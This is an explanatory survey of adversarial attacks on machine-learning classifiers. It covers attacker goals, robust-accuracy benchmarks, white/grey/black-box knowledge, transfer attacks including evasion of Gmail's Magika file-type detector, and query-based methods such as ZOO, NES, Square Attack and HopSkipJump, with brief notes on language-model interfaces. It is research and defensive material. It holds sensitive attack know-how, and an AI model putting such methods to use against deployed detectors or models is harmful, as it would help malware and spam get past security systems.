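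Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image, even with the hardest target class. However, they counted any alteration that produced the target class as a success, however large it was. The fast gradient sign method, a weaker attack that changes all pixels by the same amount in a single step, succeeded on 100% of MNIST images for the easiest class, 42% for a random class and none for the hardest. On ImageNet the figures were 100%, 2% and 0%. A paper could therefore truthfully report a success rate of 100% or 0% for this attack, depending on the target class used.

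With a strong attack and an undefended network, the choice of goal made less difference. Carlini and Wagner also measured the largest change to any single pixel. On ImageNet, this averaged 0.004 for the easiest target class, 0.006 for a random one and 0.01 for the hardest, or roughly 1, 1.5 and 2.5 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The budget that later became standard for ImageNet allows four steps, which was typically enough to reach even the hardest of the sampled classes. The goal matters more once a defence blocks some wrong answers but not others.

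### What robust accuracy measures

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers. They count an attack on an image x with correct label y as successful if there is a perturbation δ such that

argmax over c of f(x + δ)_c ≠ y, with δ in Δ

f(x + δ)_c is the model's score for class c, "argmax" picks the class with the highest score, and Δ is the set of perturbations that the budget allows. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no such perturbation exists. Nobody can check every allowed perturbation on a large network, so Croce and colleagues run a set of strong attacks and report the share of images that survive. This is an upper limit on the true figure, since a better attack might break more of them.

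The definition assumes that the attacker is error-generic, meaning that any class other than y counts as a win, and that every test image is equally valuable to the attacker. If a model has a robust accuracy of 60%, an attacker who receives one random test image and accepts any wrong answer should succeed at least 40% of the time.

This measurement is worst-case only in the perturbation, though researchers often describe it as worst-case. In Carlini and colleagues' version of the formula, the attacker finds the most damaging change to each input, and the formula averages the results over the inputs. A real indiscriminate attacker could also choose the input.

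A few years ago, 60% was a realistic robust accuracy for a good defence. Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) includes a defended CIFAR-10 model from 2019 that was 89.69% accurate on clean images and about 60.5% accurate when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 steps on a 0–255 scale. Roughly a quarter of the images it got wrong under attack were therefore ones it also got wrong without an attacker. The attack succeeded on about a third of the images that the model normally classified correctly.

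### Five attempts, or one stop sign

Suppose an attacker has five images and needs the model to misclassify at least one. At 60% robust accuracy, if the five outcomes are independent, the model classifies all five correctly under attack with probability 0.6^5 = 0.078, so the attacker succeeds about 92% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption, because five photos of the same object would tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the attacker's chance would stay at 40%. The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker, which is roughly true for a spammer but not for someone holding an altered photo up to a passport gate. However, an attacker with a copy of the model can do better than 92% by testing images privately and submitting one that works.

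More robust models are also vulnerable to repeated attempts. No CIFAR-10 model on the 2021 leaderboard came close to 95% robust accuracy, but even at that level an attacker has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts and a 90% chance in 45. A spammer sends far more than 45 messages.

An attacker who needs one particular stop sign read as one particular speed limit is much less likely to succeed. The sign may be among the 60% of images for which the attacks find nothing, and then repeating the attempt on the same image doesn't help. If it is among the other 40%, the attacks might only be able to make the model read it as "give way". Suppose there are ten kinds of sign, and each vulnerable image has exactly one reachable wrong answer, spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. An attack on a random image with a random target then succeeds 0.4/9, or about 4.4%,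 of the time. Real errors aren't spread evenly, because models confuse things that look alike, so for some pairs of image and target the chance would be close to zero.

Robust accuracy is 60% in all of these cases. To estimate the risk from that number, an operator has to know how many inputs the attacker can choose from and which errors the attacker can use.

### The goal the benchmarks chose

RobustBench covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and by 2021 it held more than 120 evaluations. Its attack leaderboards rank models by the error-generic goal and have no counterpart to Carlini and Wagner's average and worst cases. It also has a leaderboard for ordinary image corruption, such as noise, which involves no attacker.

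RobustBench uses error-specific attacks only as a way to find any wrong answer. Its standard evaluation, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, one of which aims at chosen wrong classes. It counts as a success if any of the four finds a wrong answer. When some researchers added an attack that tries many target classes, the robust accuracy of the top CIFAR-10 model of 2021 fell from 66.58% to 66.56%, and that of the third-ranked model fell from 64.64% to 64.58%. These small drops suggest that AutoAttack was already good at finding the closest wrong answer for these models.

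A sensible argument for ranking defences this way is that if an attacker can't produce any wrong answer on an image, no attacker with the same knowledge and budget can produce a chosen wrong answer. High robust accuracy is therefore evidence that a defence resists both kinds of attacker, and evaluators don't have to agree on which wrong classes matter.

Low robust accuracy is harder to interpret because it doesn't show which errors the attack caused. For example, one road-sign classifier might get 40% of images wrong under attack but only ever confuse two designs of parking sign, while another gets 35% wrong but sometimes classifies stop signs as speed limits. The second has higher robust accuracy, but a road-safety engineer would choose the first.

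Counts of how many papers evaluate each goal are hard to find. The closest substitute is a remark in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) that AutoAttack dominated most recent evaluations of robustness. AutoAttack's standard score measures the error-generic goal, so that goal presumably dominated too, at least for image classifiers at the time. The remark is an impression, not based on a count, and Carlini and Wagner's influential paper is a clear exception because it set error-generic attacks aside as "strictly less powerful".

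### Goals that motivate the research

The preference for "any wrong answer" makes more sense given why people began to study altered images. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues, whose 2014 paper drew wide attention to the problem in deep networks, wanted to understand what the networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change that would alter a classification and expected it to noticeably change the object or its background, but the changes they found were almost invisible. Biggio's own group had started from spam and malware. In the 2021 talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini likewise separates early work on generalisation, meaning how well a model copes with new inputs, from parallel work that did consider security.

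Later writers disagree about the goal in Szegedy and colleagues' experiment. Carlini and Wagner describe it as a search for an image given a chosen label, while Biggio and Roli describe it as a search for an image given any different label. The difference is minor for a study of what networks learn.

Carlini and colleagues give two reasons to study such attacks even if nobody wants the system to fail. Researchers can use the attacks to measure how far machines fall short of human perception and to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, but a deliberate search may find it. The error-generic goal suits both purposes well.

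Their third reason is to defend against real attackers. In most of their examples, the attacker wants an error in one direction, such as getting a filter to pass an explicit image as safe, a malware detector to pass a malicious program as harmless, or an ad blocker to treat an advertisement as ordinary content. Carlini and colleagues point out that the defender of a malware detector may not care about harmless programs that an attack makes look malicious.

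Robust accuracy averages over all errors, so it can hide the ones that matter to the attacker. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 500 malicious and 500 harmless programs when there is no attack. If an attack changes the verdict on 50 malicious programs and 250 harmless ones, robust accuracy is 70%, and 10% of the malware gets through. If the attack instead changes the verdict on 250 malicious programs and 50 harmless ones, robust accuracy is still 70%, but half of the malware gets through. A malware author cares only about the share of malware that gets through, and might be satisfied with either rate if they have several programs to choose from.

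The malware also has to work after it is altered. Image benchmarks allow only a small distance between the original and the altered input, but Carlini and colleagues note that a malicious program doesn't have to stay similar to the original as long as it keeps its harmful behaviour. An attack could therefore stay within the distance limit and produce a program that crashes, or exceed the limit and produce one that works. Carlini and colleagues accept that such limits match real threats poorly, a criticism that Gilmer and others had made in 2018, but defend them as a well-defined place to start.

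Impersonation is at the other extreme, since the attacker must use a particular input (the impostor's own face) and only one or a few outputs will do. Average robust accuracy over a test set of faces is of little use for measuring this threat. A more useful test would fix the impostor, list the identities that have access, and record how often an attack gets the impostor recognized as any of them.

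Road signs are probably the most familiar example, and the one that fits real attackers least well. Carlini and colleagues include them in their list, but add in a footnote that attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. People make money by getting past content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers, and in the 2021 talk Carlini urged researchers to study these real systems.

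### False positives and disruption

The attackers in those examples all want something harmful to look harmless. Few papers study attacks that make a deployed model mistake something harmless for something harmful, or that try to make the model useless by causing many such errors.

Control over the input is one reason. Malware authors can edit their own programs, but they would usually have to edit a rival's harmless program to get it blocked at deployment. A poisoning attacker, like the competitor who wants a spam filter to block rival bids, avoids this difficulty. One exception to the restriction is somebody who alters a stock photo before other people download it, which could cause a content filter to block those people's posts.

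An attacker without access to other people's inputs can still cause false alarms with its own. Xiong and colleagues describe attackers who make a network intrusion detector raise so many false alarms that its operators ignore the alerts, or that normal operation stops. Suppose analysts can examine 500 alerts a day and pick them at random. If an attacker triggers 10,000 false alarms and the detector also correctly flags the attacker's one real intrusion, the analysts have about a 5% chance of examining that intrusion that day.

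Robust accuracy doesn't measure the damage from this attack, which depends on the number of alerts and the staff available to read them. A relevant test would measure how many false alarms an attacker can cause per hour and what share of real alerts people then miss. Image benchmarks don't provide a template for such a test, because "false alarm" has no meaning for a network that sorts photos into cats, ships and lorries, and the error-generic goal treats all mistakes alike.

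The attacker's goal also determines whether a refusal counts as a successful defence. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* argues that the changes AutoAttack makes at the usual CIFAR-10 budget are so conspicuous that simple detectors catch nearly all of them, so such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detection, so an attack that is might do better. But even a perfect detector helps only against some goals. Rejecting every suspicious input stops a malware author, but it helps an attacker who wants legitimate users' files rejected and can tamper with them in transit.

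## What do white-box, grey-box and black-box mean?

Papers usually describe an attacker's knowledge with one of three labels. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training, a black-box attacker has almost none, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. Researchers disagree about what "full" and "almost none" cover, and these differences can determine whether an attack works.

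### One label for different attackers

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, collects definitions of these terms from published papers. Co and colleagues give their white-box attacker "complete knowledge of the model architecture, parameters, and training data". Shan and colleagues also call their attackers white-box and give them the architecture and parameters, but these attackers "do not have access to the training data". Hui and colleagues use "grey-box" for almost the same attacker as Shan's, one who knows nearly everything except the training data.

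The meaning of "black-box" varies too. Co and colleagues' black-box attacker knows nothing about the model and has no data for building an imitation of it. The black-box attacker in an earlier paper by Suya and colleagues doesn't know the model's parameters, but has other models trained for the same task and can test the attack on them first.

Apruzzese and colleagues add that none of these papers is wrong on its own. Comparing them can be misleading, though, because a difference between two "black-box" success rates may only reflect different definitions of the term.

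### What there is to know

Biggio and Roli list four things an attacker may know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. An attacker may also know the defence, and researchers have long argued about whether defenders should assume this.

If an attacker either knows or doesn't know each of the five, there are 2^5 = 32 combinations. On a strict reading, "white-box" covers one, "black-box" covers another, and "grey-box" covers the remaining 30. Some of the 30 hardly ever occur. For example, anybody who has a neural network's parameters almost certainly knows its architecture (the arrangement of its layers), since the parameters are useless without it. But there are many more cases than 32 because knowledge also comes in degrees. An attacker might know 60% of the features, or have data that only resemble the training data.

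### NIST's definitions and the attacker with the weights

The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues defines white-box attackers as having full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters. Black-box attackers have minimal or no knowledge. They may be able to query the model, but they know nothing else about how it was trained. Grey-box attackers fall in between. For example, one might know the architecture but not the parameters, while another might have the model and its parameters but not the training data.

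An attacker who downloads an openly published model to find inputs that fool it doesn't have the training data, so NIST's label is grey-box. But the training data isn't important for an evasion attack. The toy spam filter's gradient depends on the message and the word weights, not on the emails that produced the weights, and a neural network's gradient likewise depends only on the parameters and the input.

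Not having the training data matters for poisoning, because the attacker has to predict what a model will learn from the genuine and poisoned examples together. NIST's definition of a white-box attacker does not work for attacks on the privacy of the training data. Under that definition, someone trying to find out whether a patient's record was in the training set would already have the training set.

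So an attacker with a given set of files can be fully informed for one goal and badly informed for another. Vassilev and colleagues do present grey-box as a range, and they refer readers to a 2018 framework for classifying what falls inside it.

### Four grades instead of one label

That framework is FAIL, by Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* It grades the attacker separately on four dimensions:

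- Features: which of the properties that the model uses can the attacker read, and can it get their exact values?
- Algorithm: does the attacker know the type of algorithm, the training procedure and the parameters?
- Instances: does the attacker have all the training examples, some of them, or only similar ones, and are they enough to train a good model?
- Leverage: which features can the attacker change, and what else changes as a side effect?

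Leverage measures what the attacker controls, and the other three measure what the attacker knows. An attacker can know about a feature without being able to change it. One of the systems that Suciu and colleagues attacked predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit, using Twitter posts and public databases of flaws. Anybody can post on Twitter, but outsiders can't edit the databases, which is why the poisoning attack on this system mostly failed.

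The grades also suit commercial products better than the labels do. Suciu and colleagues give the example of a malware detector whose architecture is published but whose data, which comes from customers' machines, is private. Some of its features are publicly known, such as the system calls a program makes, while the vendor keeps others secret, such as a program's reputation score.

One experiment tested what happens when an attacker is weaker than an attack's designers assumed. It used JSMA, a well-known evasion attack that changes the pixels that most affect a network's output. The attack was run 100 times in each of 11 settings against a classifier of handwritten digits. An attacker with full knowledge succeeded 80% of the time.

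They then hid a border three or six pixels wide from the attacker, which is a little like not knowing the angle of a car's camera. The altered digits still usually fooled the attacker's own model but very rarely fooled the real one. An attacker in this position would expect to succeed and would find out otherwise only by trying the attack on the real model.

Incomplete training data also made the attack less successful. In one setting the attacker had 80% of the victim's training images plus others from the same distribution, and the success rate fell to 19%. Suciu and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing images. Part of it probably occurred because the attacker now had to train its own network, and two networks trained on the same images still end up with different parameters.

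Success dropped sharply when the attacker's leverage was limited to changing 18% of the image, but an attacker who could change 62% did as well as one who could change all of it.

Suciu and colleagues' poisoning attack on a detector of malicious Android apps succeeded about half the time when the attacker had full knowledge, but at most 12% of the time when the attacker knew only 20% or 60% of the features. Against a classifier of small photos, hiding the architecture made little difference. They conclude that keeping features secret may be a more promising defense than keeping the architecture secret. That is plausible for malware, where vendors can invent features, but the conclusion is based on a few fairly small classifiers and on the attacks of 2018.

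### Attacking a stand-in

Attackers who lack the parameters often use a transfer attack, which has four steps:

1. Collect data similar to what the real model learned from.
2. Train a surrogate model on the data, or download a ready-made one.
3. Use the surrogate's gradients to find a change that fools the surrogate.
4. Submit the changed input to the real model.

Suppose a spammer trains a surrogate of the toy filter on personal mail between friends. The surrogate learns the same weights for "claim" and "prize" as the real filter, so the advertisement scores 4 on both. The surrogate also gives "cheers" a weight of −2.5 and "weekend" a weight of −2. Adding both words lowers its score to −0.5, which means "deliver". But the real filter learned from office mail. "Cheers" never appeared in that mail, so it has weight 0, and "weekend" has weight 0.5 because spammers advertise weekend breaks.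 The real score rises to 4.5, and the filter blocks the message with slightly more confidence than before.

For a model with continuous inputs, such as pixels, a short calculation shows how much of an attack transfers. Let g be the real model's gradient and ‖g‖ its length, and suppose the attacker may move the input by a small distance ε. An attacker who knows g moves straight along it, and the loss rises by about ε‖g‖. An attacker with a surrogate moves along the surrogate's gradient instead, and the real model's loss rises by about

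ε‖g‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If the angle is 60 degrees, the attack has half the effect, and at 90 degrees it has none. The approximation holds only for small changes, but it separates two influences, the real model's sensitivity (‖g‖) and the match between the models (cos φ). Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, likewise found that the target's own vulnerability is one of the two main factors in whether an attack transfers. The other is the complexity of the surrogate.

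A transfer experiment can therefore assume that the attacker knows more about the target than the label "black-box" suggests. If the researchers train the surrogate and the target on the same dataset with the same architecture, the attacker knows a great deal about the target without querying it.

### How close does the match have to be?

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, ran into this problem when they tried to test large IT companies' models through their public interfaces and did not know what data the companies had used. Their DUMB framework asks whether attacker and victim share the same data source, model architecture and balance of classes (the share of training examples in each class). The answers give eight cases, from a match on all three to a mismatch on all three.

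They tested the cases on three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they built one dataset from Bing image searches and another from Google, then trained three kinds of network at four levels of class balance, for a total of 72 models. They ran nearly 13,000 tests using seven published attacks and six crude alterations, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square.

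Architecture mattered most: the published attacks did much better when attacker and victim used the same kind of network, and almost always failed otherwise. The strongest of the seven was the only one designed to transfer. The crude alterations became competitive when the architectures differed. Across all eight cases, they beat the published attacks in 79 to 101 of 336 comparisons, depending on the task, mostly when the architectures differed.

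The task had a large effect on how well attacks transferred. They transferred poorly to the networks that sorted bicycles from motorbikes, which were nearly perfect, and well to those that sorted men from women, which made more mistakes. Class balance also mattered. When a class made up only a fifth of the victim's training images, its members were easy to push into the other class, and pushing images the other way was very hard. This favours the attacker in malware detection and similar jobs, where the malicious class is often the small one.

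The evidence on data sources is weaker than Alecci and colleagues suggest. They conclude that using different data can reduce transfer, but they compare Bing-trained surrogates attacking Google-trained victims with the reverse, so the surrogate and victim were trained on different data in both cases. The two datasets were also quite alike, since the researchers cleaned both by hand in the same way, and a real attacker's data would probably differ more from the victim's. They acknowledge that the tasks had only two classes and were somewhat toy-like.

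### Settings that attacks had not covered

*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2024) sorts 164 attacks on image classifiers, published from 2014 to 2023, by four criteria: whether the attacker can query the model before the final attempt; whether the model returns only the label, the scores of the top few classes, or every score; how much the attacker's own data overlap with the distribution behind the target's training data; and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful surrogate.

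The table below shows where they found attacks. The first two columns describe the attacker's data, and a dash means they found no attack.

| Overlap with target's data | Amount of data | No queries | Queries, label only | Queries, top few scores | Queries, all scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Little or none | Studied | Studied | One attack | Studied |
| None | Plenty | – | – | – | – |
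| Partial | Little or none | Studied | – | – | Studied |
| Partial | Plenty | – | – | – | – |
| Complete | Little or none | Studied | Studied | – | Studied |
| Complete | Plenty | Studied | Studied | – | Studied |

Twelve of the 24 cells are empty. Eight of these cover an attacker who has plenty of data, but whose data overlap only partly, or not at all, with the target's. Suya and colleagues think this may be the most realistic attacker, because anyone can gather many roughly similar images from the internet, but few people can sample a company's private data. The column for the top few scores is also nearly empty, although commercial services commonly return those scores.

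Many attacks that need no data of their own use a downloaded model instead. If its developers trained it on images like the target's, the attacker benefits from the overlap without having any images. Suya and colleagues therefore classify these attacks by the data used to train the downloaded model, which puts most of them in the "complete overlap" rows. They warn that good ready-made models are common for images but may not exist in security-critical fields.

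Sorting attacks this way also exposed an unfair comparison. ODS-RGF, which uses surrogate models, needed 1,242 queries on average, against 2,317 for the older Square Attack, which doesn't. When Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack a surrogate as well, it needed 117, which showed that most of ODS-RGF's apparent advantage came from what its attacker knew.

They also wrote an attack for one of the neglected settings, in which the attacker sees only the top class and its score. It clearly beat the previous best attack for that setting, but mostly lost to an attack that used only the label. An attacker who sees the score can always ignore it, so having it can't be a disadvantage. The label-only attack did better because researchers had worked much harder on that problem.

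The survey covers image classifiers and ends in 2023, so later work may have filled some of the gaps.

### A detector whose weights were public

Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind tested transfer attacks on Gmail's attachment scanning in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025). Running every malware scanner on every file would be too slow, so a neural network called Magika helps identify the file type, and Gmail then sends the file to a scanner for that type. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, Gmail may never send it to the PDF scanner.

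Google had open-sourced Magika. The researchers suspected that Gmail ran the same version, and confirmed it by sending files through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with that of the public copy. An attacker could therefore compute exact gradients for part of a production security system. This practical attack used the real weights, although Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind.

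Nasr and colleagues also considered an attacker who faces a private version of the model. This attacker knows the architecture and the training code, can collect similar files (they gathered 20 million), and can afford to train surrogates. They call the attacker with the weights white-box and the one with surrogates black-box. By NIST's definitions both are grey-box, because the first lacks the training data and the second knows the architecture. Their results were far apart:

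| What the attacker had | Bytes changed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gmail's exact weights | 5 | 90% |
| Gmail's exact weights, and the file must still work | 13 | 90% |
| One surrogate with the same architecture, trained on similar data | 10 | 35% |
| Large resources for training surrogates, against the new defence | 50 | 20% |

The second row covers seven common file formats, and the other rows measure only whether Magika gets the type wrong. With Gmail's permission, the researchers tested the whole chain by sending themselves a malicious PDF, which arrived. This was a single demonstration under favourable conditions. They chose a sample that popular antivirus scanners didn't recognise, and they had to remove the ".pdf" extension because Gmail otherwise appeared to send the file straight to the PDF scanner. A recipient's computer may be unable to open a file without an extension,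 although Ubuntu, a version of Linux, could.

The 35% in the third row is the result for an attacker who had only one surrogate, with data and architecture that matched the target's about as well as anyone could hope for. Only the random elements of training differed. When the attacker trained many surrogates and looked for changes that fooled all of them at once, success approached the level of a direct attack. The same method largely overcame a different architecture and a secret choice of which bytes the model reads, although the secret choice required up to about 4,000 surrogates. Well-funded attackers can therefore use computing power to make up for much of the missing knowledge.

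Training the model on attacked files helped against small changes but lowered its accuracy, from 99% to below 90% in the strongest version. The researchers settled on scrambling each file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them, using one round of AES, a standard encryption method. The model is also trained on scrambled bytes. More rounds would hide patterns the model needs and lower its accuracy. An attacker without the key has to train surrogate models with other keys, and their gradients are a poor guide to the real model's. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has put the defence into Gmail.

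Nasr and colleagues claim only that the public version of Magika no longer helps an attacker fool the private one. They admit that the number of bytes changed is an imperfect measure of an attacker's effort, and that even random changes fool the defended model if there are enough of them. The defence wouldn't stop someone who obtained the key and the weights, or who could send the deployed model a very large number of test files.

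## How much can an attacker do by querying the model?

An attacker without the model's weights or a good surrogate can still send inputs to the deployed model and learn from its answers. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek asked how many queries a spammer needs to find a message that the filter accepts and that stays close to the original advertisement.

### The cheapest accepted message

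Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can submit any other message to see whether the filter blocks it. Every change to the ideal advertisement has a cost. The attacker wants the accepted message with the lowest total cost, and doesn't need to reconstruct the filter to find it.

Lowd and Meek proved their main results for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the toy spam filter does. If the features can take any numerical value, the attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest possible cost, for any ε above zero. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features, and each extra digit of precision adds only a few queries per feature. The method has four steps:

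1. Change the blocked message one feature at a time to match the accepted one. When the verdict flips, the last feature changed must have a weight other than zero.
2. Adjust that feature to find the decision boundary, then move a known distance away from it.
3. From there, change each other feature on its own until the verdict flips. If "prize" flips it after a third of a unit and "claim" after half a unit, their weights are in the ratio 3 to 2.
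4. Go back to the ideal advertisement and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

The problem is harder when each word is either present or absent. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every filter. But if every change counts equally, the attacker can still find an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from a message the filter accepts and keeps undoing a change, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. If a solution with fewer than half as many changes existed, its best change would help more than the two weakest current ones combined, so the attacker could still replace those two with it.

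These guarantees don't cover every classifier. If a filter accepts only two messages in the whole space and the attacker knows one, finding the other takes a lucky guess or an exponentially long search. The Berkeley group later extended the results to classifiers whose blocked or accepted region is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. Huang and colleagues explain that the attacker needs only partial knowledge of the boundary in these cases too.

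A polynomial number of queries can still be large. Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand, and ran the attack 1,000 times for each filter and word list. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the attacker needed a median of 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With the 1,000 most common English words, the medians were 25,000 and 10,000. More than half of the messages found were within 17% of the lowest cost, and none exceeded it by more than 50%.

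These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed the verdict (16% against the first filter and 28% against the second). Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and say that knowledge of email could greatly reduce the number of queries. Still, a spammer using it would have to send each query as an email to a test account, and hope that the operator didn't retrain the filter in the meantime.

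### Estimating a gradient from scores

A neural network's gradient changes from one input to the next, so an attacker can't learn a single set of weights and be done. But if the model returns its confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient at any input by finite differences:

ĝ_i = [f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)] / 2h

Here f is the loss the attacker calculates from the scores, x is the input, e_i is a change of one unit to only the i-th number in the input, and h is a small step. If raising one colour value by 0.0001 gives a loss of 1.30005, and lowering it by the same amount gives 1.29995, the estimated gradient for that value is 0.0001/0.0002, or 0.5.

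A full estimate takes two queries for each number in the input. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 numbers, so one estimate takes 536,406 queries. An attack may need hundreds of estimates, because the attacker has to make a new one after each small change to the image.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) avoids estimating the full gradient by updating 128 values at a time. On large images it also searches for a coarse 32 by 32 pattern of noise and enlarges it to cover the picture, which leaves 3,072 values to find instead of 268,203. For harder images it moves on to finer patterns and uses more queries on the regions that have changed most.

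The ZOO attack fooled a large ImageNet classifier on 88.9% of 150 images when any wrong label counted as success. Each attack could use up to 384,000 queries, two for each of 192,000 gradient estimates. The changes to the images were about three times as large as those of a white-box attack, but still hard to see. The researchers also chose one difficult case, in which the classifier had to label a bagel "grand piano". That attack first succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries.

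Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used a method called natural evolution strategies (NES), which tests random patterns across the whole image instead of one number at a time:

ĝ = (1/2nσ) Σ u_i · [P(x + σu_i) − P(x − σu_i)]

Each u_i is a pattern of random noise, n is the number of patterns, σ sets their strength, and P is the probability the model gives to the attacker's target class. If adding a pattern raises this probability, the estimate moves towards that pattern. The estimate is rough when n is small, but this matters little because the attack uses only the sign of each entry. A smaller n also leaves more of the query budget for further steps.

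Ilyas and colleagues tested NES on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target class, and allowed each colour value to change by at most 5% of the brightness range. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries. They quote a price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries for Clarifai's commercial image classifier. At that rate, the median attack would have cost about $28, and a single full finite-difference estimate nearly $1,300.

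Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), uses no gradients. It first adds vertical stripes one pixel wide that use the whole perturbation budget. It then picks a square at random, pushes each colour inside it to one end of the allowed range, and queries the model once. It keeps the square only if the loss moves the right way. The squares shrink as the attack goes on. This works partly because image networks scan pictures with small square filters, which makes them sensitive to such patterns.

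When any wrong answer counted as a success, Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on ImageNet than the previous best attack of its kind. It averaged 2,317 queries in a later comparison by Suya and colleagues. Andriushchenko and colleagues' chart of average queries includes only successful attacks, a common practice that makes a method look more efficient if it fails on hard images. This doesn't explain Square Attack's lead, because Square Attack also succeeded more often.

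### What the interface returns

ZOO estimates a gradient from tiny differences between two scores. If a service rounded its scores to two decimal places, the two scores would usually be identical and the estimated gradient would be zero. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, note that adding some randomness to a model severely disrupts this kind of estimate.

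Ilyas and colleagues found that attacks took more queries and succeeded less often when the interface returned less information. With only the top class and its probability, the median number of queries rose from 11,550 to 49,624 and the success rate fell to 93.6%. In this setting, the attack starts from a picture of the target class, because the original image wouldn't have that class on top. It then gradually blends in the original while keeping the target class on top. The same approach got Google's commercial image-recognition service to return a chosen wrong label, although the service gave at most ten labels and its scores were not probabilities.

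When the model returned only its top label, without a score, the attack used a median of 2.7 million queries, about 230 times as many as with full scores. It succeeded on 90 of 100 images. To estimate the missing score, the attacker adds random noise to the image many times and counts how often the model still returns the wanted label, so each estimate takes many queries.

The same distinctions apply to language models, which calculate a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. An interface that returns all these probabilities gives the attacker scores, one that returns them only for the few most likely tokens gives partial scores, and one that returns only text is close to label-only access. A provider can make attacks harder without changing the model by returning fewer probabilities or limiting requests. Fine-tuning access lets customers upload examples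 on which the provider trains a private version of the model. This goes beyond querying because customers control some of the training data. If the provider also reports the loss on those examples, that is another kind of score.

### Walking along the boundary

Brendel and colleagues argue that label-only attacks are the most relevant to real systems, which rarely reveal scores. To get an image misclassified, their Boundary Attack starts with a different image that already gets a label the attacker wants. Random noise usually works if the attacker accepts any wrong label, and any picture of the target class works if the attacker wants a specific one. The attack then takes a small random step that keeps the same distance from the original image, followed by a small step towards the original. If the new image still gets a label the attacker wants, the attack keeps it and repeats the process.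 Otherwise, it tries another step.

The attack adjusts its step size so that roughly half of the sideways steps leave the image misclassified. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary. On three ImageNet networks, the final changes were about as small as those from white-box attacks, but the attack took a very long time to find them. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) put the number of queries at more than 100,000 per image.

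Later attacks find the boundary by binary search. The attacker draws a line from the original image to a misclassified one and queries the midpoint. If the model misclassifies the midpoint, the boundary lies in the half nearer the original; otherwise it lies in the other half. Each query halves the remaining segment, so ten queries narrow it to 1/1,024 of the line's length.

HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), combines this search with an estimate of the boundary's direction. It finds a point on the boundary, adds small random patterns r_i to that point, and asks for the label each time. The direction to move in is

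v = (1/n) Σ z_i · r_i

where z_i is 1 if the model gets the altered image wrong and −1 if it doesn't. This resembles the NES formula, with a yes or no in place of a difference between scores. At the boundary the two answers are about equally likely, so each query is as informative as a yes-or-no answer can be. The attack then moves in direction v, searches back to the boundary, and starts again from a point closer to the original image.

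An attack that searches hundreds of lines uses thousands of queries, even if it needs only ten to locate the model's decision boundary along each line. *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of these queries by comparing directions without locating the boundary. If an image at a certain distance in one direction fools the model and an image at the same distance in another direction doesn't, the first direction is better.

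### Which queries to count

Debenedetti and colleagues ran five label-only attacks on the same ImageNet network, counting any wrong answer as a success. In the table below, OPT and Sign-OPT estimate how the distance to the boundary varies with direction. OPT measures each distance by binary search, while Sign-OPT only checks whether the boundary has become closer. RayS changes every colour value by the same amount, up or down, and improves the pattern by reversing the direction of change in rectangular blocks. The last column counts the queries that the model assigned to the image's original class, which the attacker is trying to escape.

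| Attack | Limit on the change | Median queries | Queries still in the original class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT | Euclidean distance of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | Euclidean distance of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | Euclidean distance of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | Euclidean distance of 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | 8 of 255 brightness steps | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
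| RayS | 8 of 255 brightness steps | 328 | 244 (74%) |

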